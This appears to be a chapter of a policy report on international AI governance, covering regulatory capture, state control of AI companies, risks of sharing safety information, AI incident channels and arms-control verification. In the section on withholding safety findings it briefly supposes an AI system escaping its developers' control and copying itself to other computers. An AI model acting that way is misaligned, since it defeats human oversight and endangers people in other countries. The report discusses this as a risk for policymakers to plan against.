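The most common objection to including companies is regulatory capture, in which the rules come to serve the industry instead of the public. George Stigler, an American economist, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Even a rule that looks fair can keep competitors out if it imposes a fixed cost. Suppose outside testing costs 20 million dollars per model. That is 0.4 per cent of a 5 billion dollar model budget, but 20 per cent of a 100 million dollar one.

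In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed American legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Donald Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

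The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Assessments and testing could burden smaller developers, although a threshold based on computing power would exempt most of them. The waiting period would mainly slow the leaders, because only a company with a much stronger model would have to wait, and competitors might catch up in the meantime. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. Their support makes it less likely that a slowdown would benefit only Anthropic, but the leading companies could still all benefit while everyone else loses out.

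A month earlier, Anthropic had faced almost the opposite complaint. Politico published a bill the company had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Under Anthropic's bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, a provision Anthropic said it would rewrite. This complaint is also about capture, because an industry can gain from weak rules as well as from rules that burden its competitors.

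Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, says that big companies exaggerate extreme risks to obtain rules that would lock out smaller ones. People who make this accusation have interests of their own. Mistral is one of those smaller companies, and it came last in the Future of Life Institute's ranking. Whoever proposes a rule, the practical remedy is to ask what each clause would cost each developer, and to leave the final drafting to people who don't work for any of them.

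### How far a company is separate from its state

If a government controls a company, giving the company a seat gives the government a second one. The Technology Innovation Institute is part of Abu Dhabi's government, so it was hardly an independent signatory in Seoul. Zhipu is a private company, but eight months after Seoul the US Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist for helping to modernise China's military. The company denies having military ties.

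Chinese law gives the state strong claims on private companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation to support and cooperate with intelligence work. Under a regulation from 2021, technology companies must report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. Later that year an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it as well. A Chinese developer that discovered a dangerous ability in its model would therefore have good reason to be cautious about warning anyone abroad.

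American law can also compel companies, for example to hand over foreigners' communications, but they have more room to resist. In 2016 Apple publicly refused to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's phone, and the bureau dropped its case after finding another way to unlock it.

In 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its Claude models, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In June, within days of the release of Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. According to the Future of Life Institute, similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. The government can thus stop an American company from selling a product, even though the company can take it to court.

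A company may not know what its government does with its models. When journalists asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. An honest company witness before an AI body could therefore be unable to answer the most important question about military AI, which is how armed forces use it.

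Companies sometimes go further than their governments require. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned by entities in China or other countries where it does not offer its products. It argued that such owners could face legal demands to share data or help intelligence services. A few weeks later the US government adopted a similar ownership test in an export-control rule, which it soon suspended under the trade truce.

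Commercial interests can also encourage cooperation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that American and Chinese companies cooperate more than their governments do, because companies want suppliers and customers. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced a neural network design that greatly advanced the field.

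These cases suggest that American companies are more independent than Chinese ones, but that neither can promise an international body something their own government forbids. A company's relationship with its government also affects who hears bad news first. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, they told the US government before announcing the discovery in a joint statement in December 2026.

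### INTELSAT's separate roles for states and operators

INTELSAT had to give a role to companies tied to their governments. Its members founded it in 1964 through two agreements, to run the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Governments signed one agreement, which set out the organisation's purpose and structure. Each government then chose a telecommunications operator to sign the other, which covered finance, construction and operation.

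Most of these operators were state telephone authorities. The American one, Comsat, was a private company that Congress created in 1962, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Comsat started with about 60 per cent of the votes and also managed the network. Some important decisions needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5 per cent of the votes. European governments complained that Comsat was using its position to win business for American aerospace companies.

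The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, separated the roles more clearly. Governments met in an assembly where each had one vote. Operators sat on a board where votes depended on investment, and no member could normally cast more than 40 per cent of the total. Comsat gradually gave up managing the network.

INTELSAT also restricted access to some technology. It shared designs for ground stations widely, even with the Soviet Union, which led a rival satellite organisation. But for almost two decades all its launches took place in Florida, partly because launch equipment could also be used for missiles.

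An AI body could copy part of this arrangement by having governments decide which risks to forbid and developers advise on how to test for them. But INTELSAT's operators jointly owned a network and all gained when it worked, while AI developers compete and would mostly gain from looser limits. A board of developers with power to decide which models are dangerous would have the conflict of interest that critics see in Amodei's plan. Comsat's early dominance is also a warning, because the other members depended on its money and knowledge and needed nine years to reduce its formal power.

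### Outside evaluators inside laboratories

Governments can also learn what companies know by having outsiders work in the companies' laboratories. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to that of its employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI later brought in four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, each with an agreed scope. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), they publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

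Such evaluators can see how a company uses a model internally before release, which an outsider testing the finished product would miss. The company gets no say over international rules in return for this access. For a government that mainly wants information, using these evaluators is better than giving the company a vote, and more reliable than calling its chief executive as a witness.

Unlike bank examiners, who work for public authorities and have legal powers, the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are there because the companies agreed to have them. Even legal powers may not keep examiners independent. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. His 2009 report found that its staff had become too deferential to the banks they examined, and that some depended on the banks' goodwill for information.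 Evaluators who need a laboratory's permission to return are under more pressure to defer than bank examiners are.

Amodei's proposed law would remove some of that pressure by making evaluators compulsory in the United States. It would help other governments less, because they would still depend on evaluators they had not chosen, whose reports on American models would leave out confidential information.

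## Which information is sensitive and what its disclosure could do

Anthropic and OpenAI can remove confidential passages from an evaluator's report because disclosing them would help a competitor copy a product or help someone break into a hospital's computers. Information is sensitive, rather than merely confidential, if disclosing it could strengthen a rival's capabilities, expose a weakness or help a government harm people.

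An AI body might share eight kinds of information, which differ in who could misuse them.

| Information | Who could misuse it | How |
|---|---|---|
| General risk findings | weapons programmes, occasionally | getting an idea they had missed |
| Safety methods | rival developers | making a model more reliable for military or commercial use |
| Test results on weapons-related abilities | terrorists, weapons programmes | choosing the most helpful model, or learning from the test questions |
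| Incident reports | intelligence services, attackers | finding out which systems fail, and repeating the failure |
| Software flaws | state hackers, criminals | breaking in before owners install a repair |
| Security arrangements | thieves, saboteurs | planning a way around a laboratory's defences |
| Model weights | anyone with enough computing power | running the model and stripping out its safeguards |
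| Data about people | repressive governments | finding and punishing critics or their relatives |

Within each category, the harm a disclosure could do depends heavily on its level of detail. A safety institute could warn other governments that a new model gives untrained people real help with growing a virus. The warning would let those governments prepare, and a terrorist who saw it would learn little except which model to try. If the institute also sent its test questions and the correct answers, it would be sharing something closer to a manual.

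Information also varies in how long it stays dangerous. A software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once owners install the patch. Nobody can recall model weights once they are copied, and the copies stay useful until better models are freely available. Disclosing a dissident's name can put that person at risk for decades.

The number of recipients also affects the risk. If each member of an AI body has a probability p of leaking a document, and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among n members is:

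1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each member of a body has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a shared document, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 18 per cent in a body of ten, the founding size of the network of AI safety institutes. It is 54 per cent among WAICO's 38 members and 98 per cent among the UN's 193. The 2 per cent is invented, and real leaks are not independent, since the same hackers may attack several members. But a body open to every state should probably treat anything it circulates as published. It could still circulate general findings about risk, but not model weights.

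Information could also leak from the body's own offices. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American networks, said in December 2026 that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" AI companies (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). An office that held descriptions of every company's defences would be a more attractive target than any single company.

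### Four risks of cooperating on safety research

The most systematic attempt to sort safety research by how safely rivals can share it comes from Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers at universities and think tanks. They identify four risks for a state that cooperates with a rival:

- the research could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones;
- it could improve the rival's capabilities more than the state's own;
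- it could expose secrets about other technology, for example if the two sides studied how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure and had to describe that infrastructure first;
- it could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that the two sides write together.

They then apply these risks to four areas of research: verification methods, protocols, evaluations and infrastructure.

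Verification means checking a claim that somebody has already made, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. This reveals less than an open-ended investigation. For example, asking whether a developer used a particular dataset only confirms or refutes a claim, whereas asking what data it used could uncover something new. Bucknall and colleagues therefore think that research on verification will rarely make AI more capable. But they warn that designing a check that runs on a chip may require detailed knowledge of the chip, and that a dishonest partner could build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance later. To guard against hidden flaws, they propose developing the methods in public and paying outsiders to find mistakes.

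Protocols are written procedures and good practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly record what all the parties already know, and the parties can write them without access to each other's models. The main danger is political, because governments and companies try to write standards that favour themselves, as Chinese companies did with facial recognition at the ITU.

Evaluations are harder to share. Testers need techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, and a developer can use the same techniques to improve the model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and which some developers have since built into their models' standing instructions. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a score to aim for. Testing a model's hacking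 skills may draw on secret knowledge, and a joint test may give the partner access to the model itself. Tests for bias or false statements raise fewer of these problems.

Research infrastructure, meaning computers and software, is hard to share safely because it has so many uses. A partner could tamper with a computing cluster built for safety experiments or use it to develop something harmful. General software for running tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, is probably safer to share.

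Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals will find it easier to cooperate on verification methods and protocols than on evaluations and infrastructure, though the researchers do not advise against trying to cooperate on all four. Their conclusion is expert judgement based on reasoning and historical examples, not on measurements of how much past exchanges helped a rival.

The ranking also compares only risks, because the researchers left the benefits for later work. Jointly testing whether models help people make pathogens may be riskier than agreeing on a glossary but still far more worthwhile. The favourable verdict on verification applies only to research on the methods. Inspectors who use those methods inside a working data centre could see much more than the researchers who designed them.

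The dialogue that Scott Bessent described before the Shenzhen summit would have included a line for incident alerts and the sharing of testing methods. The alert line is easier because it mainly needs agreed procedures, whereas sharing testing methods could reveal how to draw out more of a model's abilities. If Bucknall and colleagues are right, the two governments should start with the alerts and with tests of less sensitive abilities.

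### Microsoft's warnings to security companies

Companies already make this kind of decision about software flaws. Under the Microsoft Active Protections Program, Microsoft tells security companies around the world about flaws in its products before it tells the public, so they can have protection ready for their customers. Members have included Chinese companies.

In May 2025 a Vietnamese researcher, Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents, at a hacking contest. Microsoft notified the programme's members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Attackers were exploiting SharePoint servers as early as 7 July, and Microsoft's first repair did not fully stop them. *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity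 Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, reported that the attackers broke into dozens of government agencies and companies.

Microsoft blamed the attacks on three groups based in China and linked two of them to the Chinese state. Some specialists suspected that a member of the programme had leaked the warnings. Beijing denied involvement, according to Kaohoon International's *Microsoft Limits Chinese Access to Early Alert for Cybersecurity Breach*.

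The suspicion drew on the Chinese rule that requires companies to report security flaws to the industry ministry, the same rule that got Alibaba Cloud into trouble over Log4j. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced how the ministry passes these reports to organisations that work with China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency. A warning meant for defenders could therefore reach hackers without anyone breaking Chinese law.

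In July 2025, after investigating whether there had been a leak, Microsoft limited access for companies in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", a spokesperson said in Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Those companies now get a general written description instead of proof-of-concept code, which is a working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, according to Paganini (2025) in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*.

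The dates fit a leak but don't prove one. By July several people outside Microsoft knew about the flaw, and a skilled group could have found it independently. Microsoft's new rule doesn't depend on whether there was a leak, because it applies to any company with a certain legal duty, even one that has done nothing wrong. An international AI body could copy this by asking whether each member's law forces recipients to pass information to the state's hackers, which is easier to establish than whether the member is trustworthy.

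The rule leaves Microsoft's users in China, including the local offices of foreign companies, worse off because their security providers now have less information for building protection. It also restricts only one way a government could learn about a flaw. An American or European company could still voluntarily tell its own intelligence service about one.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

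A much more serious disclosure concerned weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the US government before telling the public. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said they had found the weaknesses separately "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. They consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates.

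According to an Axios report summarised in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026), the companies began private talks in the summer with the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body. Google took part to a lesser extent, and other people found out much later.

| When | Who | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
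| From the summer | two US agencies | that AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption |
| 2 December | the public | that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography now in use |
| By 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | that the discovery was new and valid, and probably which algorithms it affected |
| 5 December | the public | that Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses, and that these were mathematical |

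Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's chief technology officer, told journalists that Britain heard from its American partner through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms and said that questions about the secrecy were "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). It is unclear which other governments the United States briefed. Everyone who relied on the public announcements, whether a bank in Almaty or a ministry in Beijing, learned that there was a problem but not what it was.

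Any government, including China's, could still protect itself without knowing the flaw by adopting post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The new standards for it are public, and the two companies say the weaknesses don't affect them. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to it. With ordinary software, however, attackers can often work out the flaw by studying the repair.

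But people who don't know which algorithms are weak can't tell which to replace first or how fast, so they can't judge whose schedule is right. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended. Britain, which had been briefed, kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for its highest-priority systems.

Governments that weren't told also have to trust the NSA, and some have reason not to. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the agency had planted a weakness in an official American standard for generating random numbers. The standards agency later withdrew the standard. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reported that European officials and researchers feared having to rely on American intelligence agencies as the final judges of their security.

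Partial disclosure caused confusion too. On 30 November Anthropic had announced a different attack on the post-quantum standards, a theoretical one that independent cryptographers called impractical. When the NSA issued its warning two days later, even specialists struggled to tell how serious the threat was. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), cryptocurrency prices plunged, and the US government and the companies then coordinated their statements to calm people down.

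American officials may restrict such research further, partly because they fear that China could steal it. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the NSA might require security clearances for this work and ask to see the findings first. Reuters also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused work. The NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

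Companies and independent experts replied that such controls would harm national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*). People trust a code because many others have tried and failed to break it. If only researchers with American clearances may try, a Chinese or Russian team could find a weakness first and have no reason to warn anybody. This is a good argument against restricting who can do the research, but a weaker one for publishing a working attack before banks and governments have replaced the old codes.

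### What an AI incident report might contain

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but have not published a list of what either would report. The most detailed public proposal comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Its paper *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Karson and Koh) defines an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This definition would not cover a model that slowly gets worse.

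The channel would carry technical facts about dangers that both countries share, such as a system out of human control, a criminal group with stolen weights, or an accident that spreads abroad. It would exclude intelligence, accusations about who was responsible, and attacks that one government blames on the other. Reporting would be voluntary.

Suppose an American company discovers that criminals have copied one of its models and are using it to attack hospitals in several countries. The US government could tell Beijing when the attacks began, what sort of system the criminals were using, which kinds of computers were at risk and how to recognise an attack. It would leave out who the criminals were, how they got past the company's security and how American agencies found them.

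Some facts are both useful to share and risky to disclose. A description of how to recognise the attacks helps Chinese hospitals but also reveals what American monitors can detect. Confirming that the weights are in circulation could prompt Chinese intelligence to look for a copy. In the first hours, nobody may know whether the thieves work for a government. An official deciding whether the case belongs in the channel would then have to guess who was responsible, even if the report left that out.

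Karson and Koh think a new channel is needed because the existing ones are slow and political. A call on the telephone link between the American and Chinese defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. Karson and Koh would put civilian agencies in charge of the new channel and have them exchange routine messages, so that the people at each end know one another before an emergency.

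The proposal would probably disclose little that a rival could use, since each government chooses what to send. But for the same reason, neither government could assume that no accident had happened just because the other hadn't reported one. A government might hide an embarrassing accident, or it might not know about it, since Karson and Koh say both countries' domestic systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped. The channel would be most useful for accidents that a government is already anxious to explain.

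### Harm to individuals

States are usually careful with their own secrets because they suffer if a rival gets them. They have less reason to be careful with information about another country's dissidents, since a government that passes on an exile's address may lose nothing and may even gain some goodwill.

Governments can misuse international systems for sharing information. Interpol, through which police forces in 196 countries exchange information, issues red notices, which ask police everywhere to find and provisionally arrest a wanted person. Governments have used these notices against their critics, even though Interpol's constitution forbids any involvement in political, military, religious or racial matters.

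In July 2021 Moroccan police arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur computer engineer who had been living in Turkey, on a red notice that China had requested. Interpol cancelled the notice the following month after receiving new information, but a Moroccan court still approved his extradition that December. Morocco kept him in prison until February 2025, then released him without sending him to China. In 2018 Thailand arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer with refugee status in Australia, on a notice that Bahrain had requested. Interpol withdrew that notice within days, but Thailand held him for more than two months.

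Most Interpol notices concern ordinary crime, and in 2016 Interpol set up a team to check notices more thoroughly. But an organisation that has shared information with 196 police forces can't undo the disclosure by withdrawing it.

An AI body could unintentionally create similar risks. A report that someone had misused a chatbot might include the person's email address, location and questions. If the person had asked how to get around China's internet censorship, Beijing could call that a cybersecurity offence. Explaining what the system did seldom requires such details, so the simplest protection is to leave them out.

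Police need names and messages to prosecute people, which is why the UN Cybercrime Convention has been contentious. Under the convention, states help one another collect and share electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning an offence that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison, whether or not it involves hacking. Insulting the king of Thailand qualifies, since it carries up to fifteen years.

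Supporters point out that fraudsters and people who share images of child abuse often keep their data on servers abroad. The Council of Europe's older cybercrime convention, which most democracies have joined, covers electronic evidence of any crime, with no four-year minimum. As a safeguard, the UN text lets a state refuse a request if the act is not a crime under its own law, or if it has good grounds to think the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnicity. Under another clause, nothing in the convention permits the suppression of human rights. Iran tried to delete that clause in the final negotiations and lost by 102 votes to 23.

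These safeguards work when the state that holds the evidence wants to protect the person. Human-rights groups are more worried about repressive governments helping each other, because a right to refuse makes no difference when a government is willing to help. This is less of a problem under the older convention, because its members are mostly democracies and countries outside the Council of Europe can join only by invitation. A values test is therefore easier to justify for sharing data about people than for AI bodies in general. A government's treatment of its critics is much more relevant to whether it should receive a list of a model's users than to whether it should be told that the model is dangerous.

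### The cost of withholding safety findings

Secrecy about safety can also harm the state that keeps the secret. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a technique that makes an AI system less likely to copy or improve itself without human approval. If American laboratories had such a technique and kept it from Chinese ones, a Chinese system might escape its developers' control and spread to computers in the United States.

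Whether to share a finding depends on how much it would reduce that danger and how much it would help the rival in other ways. Suppose a technique would cut the chance of a disaster that reaches the United States from 3 to 2 per cent, and the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm. Sharing the technique would then prevent 10 units of expected harm. If it would also make Chinese military AI more reliable, adding a 5 per cent chance of 100 units of harm, sharing would add 5 units of expected harm, so the United States should still share it. If a technique did less for safety and more for reliability, the United States could easily be better off withholding it.

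People often say that a rival would discover the same thing anyway. The more likely that is, the less it matters whether the information is shared, but this likelihood doesn't show which choice is right. In this example, an 80 per cent chance of independent discovery would reduce the benefit of sharing from 10 to 2 and the harm from 5 to 1. Sharing would still be better, but by 1 instead of 5.

The numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones well. The benefit also depends on the rival using what it receives, and a developer in a hurry may ignore a technique that makes its model slower or more expensive.

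Secrecy is often impractical for general safety methods because anyone can read the published papers on them. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, although most American papers have no foreign co-author. The harder decisions concern what laboratories and governments have not published, such as a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards.

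A warning about a weak safeguard is most useful to a rival developer before it releases a model. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, and they can't repair copies that others have downloaded. If an American institute found that a common safeguard fails against requests about pathogens, it could tell a Chinese developer to test for the problem before publication, without sharing the dangerous questions or answers. The same warning a month after publication would improve safety much less and might show attackers which downloaded models to try.

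## How verification exposes secrets and how the exposure can be limited

A government has much less control over what inspectors learn than over what it tells another government in a warning. Someone checking a data centre for forbidden AI training would also see where the building is, how its owners protect it and perhaps what else its computers do.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the American political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this problem the transparency-security trade-off. Monitoring open enough to prove that a state is complying may reveal enough to endanger it. The world spent about 2.7 trillion dollars on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could often have kept the same balance of power for less by agreeing to limits. Coe and Vaynman argue that states seldom agree because monitoring would show their rivals too much. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but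 a state can dispel that fear by letting its rival monitor it.

### Two conditions for a deal

In the model, state B can try to build a weapon. State A wants to prevent this and can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. In each round, A proposes terms for settling their dispute, and B decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to arm. If B refuses monitoring, A relies on spies and satellites. Monitoring gives A a better chance of detecting an attempt to arm, but it may also help A in a war, because A's inspectors can pick out targets or recruit agents.

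A deal has to meet a transparency requirement, which means that cheating must not pay. B complies if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here k is the cost of trying to build the weapon, λ is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt. S is the total gain from having a deal, which A can use to reward B. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than under punishment, and δ is the weight both states give to the next round compared with this one. The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is what B can expect to lose by cheating, since a successful attempt becomes known at once and A detects a failed one with probability τ. A higher τ, meaning better monitoring, raises the left-hand side, so τ must reach some minimum to keep B from cheating.

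A deal must also keep B secure. If inspections reveal too much, A may do better by attacking B than by keeping the deal, so there is a maximum τ that is safe for B. If the minimum τ is above this maximum, no deal with inspectors is possible. If A's own spies and satellites already provide the minimum τ, the two states can agree without inspectors.

In the model, if inspections revealed only whether B was complying, some deal would always be possible, however much B wanted to cheat, because B could safely accept as much inspection as A needed. Real negotiations are harder because inspections can raise false alarms and each state may not know what the other wants. The model leaves out both problems.

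A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose racing is worth 0 to a state and mutual restraint is worth 10. Cheating is worth 25 if undetected and 0 if detected. Inspectors visit a share t of the state's sites, so they detect cheating with probability t. Inspection also exposes secrets, a loss of c × t to the state whether or not it cheats.

The state complies if 10 − ct ≥ 25(1 − t) − ct. The loss from inspection, ct, cancels out, so t must be at least 0.6. But the state joins only if 10 − ct ≥ 0, so t can be at most 10/c.

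| Cost of exposure (c) | Inspection needed | Most the state will accept | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% of sites | 50% | no |
| 12 | 60% of sites | about 83% | yes |
| 5 | 60% of sites | 100% | yes |

Spies and satellites can also make a deal possible. If they catch 30 per cent of the cheating at sites that inspectors don't visit, compliance requires 10 ≥ 25 × 0.7(1 − t), so inspectors need to visit only about 43 per cent of sites, which even a state with c = 20 would accept.

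### UN inspectors in Iraq

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to check that Iraq complied, and gave the nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The United States could not have checked Iraq's weapons programmes alone. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and for years afterwards it concealed most of its work on biological weapons. Inspectors learned much of the truth only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995 because of a family dispute.

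The United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam, and his security depended on the places inspectors most needed to see. Iraq's Special Security Organisation both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded the president. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them, and knowing their layout would have helped anyone plotting against him. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites connected to his security.

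These fears were well founded. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American agents had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and had intercepted Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM. By then the inspectors had left, and the United States and Britain had bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998. Their targets included buildings of the Special Security Organisation.

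Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to revive them once sanctions ended. Senior American officials took its obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons. This mistake contributed to the invasion of 2003, after which American investigators found no such weapons.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is probably too strong, because inspections could have shown whether Iraq had the weapons but could not make the United States accept Saddam. Madeleine Albright, then secretary of state, said in 1997 that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons, so openness promised Iraq little. In December 2002 Iraq let new inspectors into a palace, but the invasion still came just over three months later.

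Iraq also shows that having the UN run inspections does not remove the trade-off. UNSCOM relied on governments to lend it staff, equipment and intelligence, which gave their spies access. The commission that replaced it employed its inspectors directly. An AI body that borrowed American engineers to inspect Chinese data centres would have the same weakness as UNSCOM.

### The interwar years and the Cold War

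Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British navy was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. Armies and air forces were harder to limit, because conscripts could return to the ranks and factories could switch from airliners to bombers.

Inspectors could have checked those forces, as they had in defeated Germany, but Britain did not want to be inspected itself. Its navy admitted in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspections would show the French how little Britain could do to keep that promise. Even the inspections in Germany were incomplete, because the German army secretly trained pilots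 in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors had no access.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 their positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only in the number of inspections a year. Washington wanted seven and Moscow offered three. That summer they agreed on a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. They failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, but in 1972 they limited long-range missiles without inspectors, because satellites could by then count the silos.

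Satellites could not keep track of the smaller missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union carried on trucks. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that this would let Soviet inspectors examine its stealth technology. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 instead let each side station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on an online forum, describes how American inspectors at a Russian plant X-rayed any departing container big enough to hold a banned missile. They could recognise the banned type without studying the designs of permitted ones.

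Coe and Vaynman's cases cover arms races that account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But the only way to measure how severe the trade-off was is to read what officials said about it, and their judgements can change for political reasons. In the 1980s, for example, Soviet leaders decided that their generals were mainly using secrecy to cover up waste and incompetence. Vaynman's 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, argues that uncertainty caused by new leaders or unrest can make arms control possible.

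### Technology with both civilian and military uses

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two properties to explain why some technologies are harder to control than others. One is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The other is how many uses the technology has in a country's economy and armed forces, which determines how much else inspectors will see. Vaynman and Volpe use these properties to sort 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves.

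| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements | warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spies, satellites or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | drones and cyber weapons: no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone". Satellites moved into it during the 1970s, when armed forces and businesses both came to depend on them and a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons then failed. The only agreement in the dead zone is the ban on biological weapons. It has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

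A civilian nuclear programme is also hard to tell from a weapons programme, since the same plant can enrich uranium for either. But countries keep nuclear plants separate from most other facilities, so inspectors learn little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but not that the inspectors would learn about the rest of the country's defences.

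Vaynman and Volpe think AI belongs in the dead zone. The same model can help a hospital or an army, and inspectors might have to examine its inner workings to find out which. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead, for example by forbidding certain attacks. This approach would suit a ban on using AI to shut down power grids in peacetime, but not efforts to prevent an engineered pandemic or an uncontrollable AI system, because the first proof of a violation might be the disaster itself.

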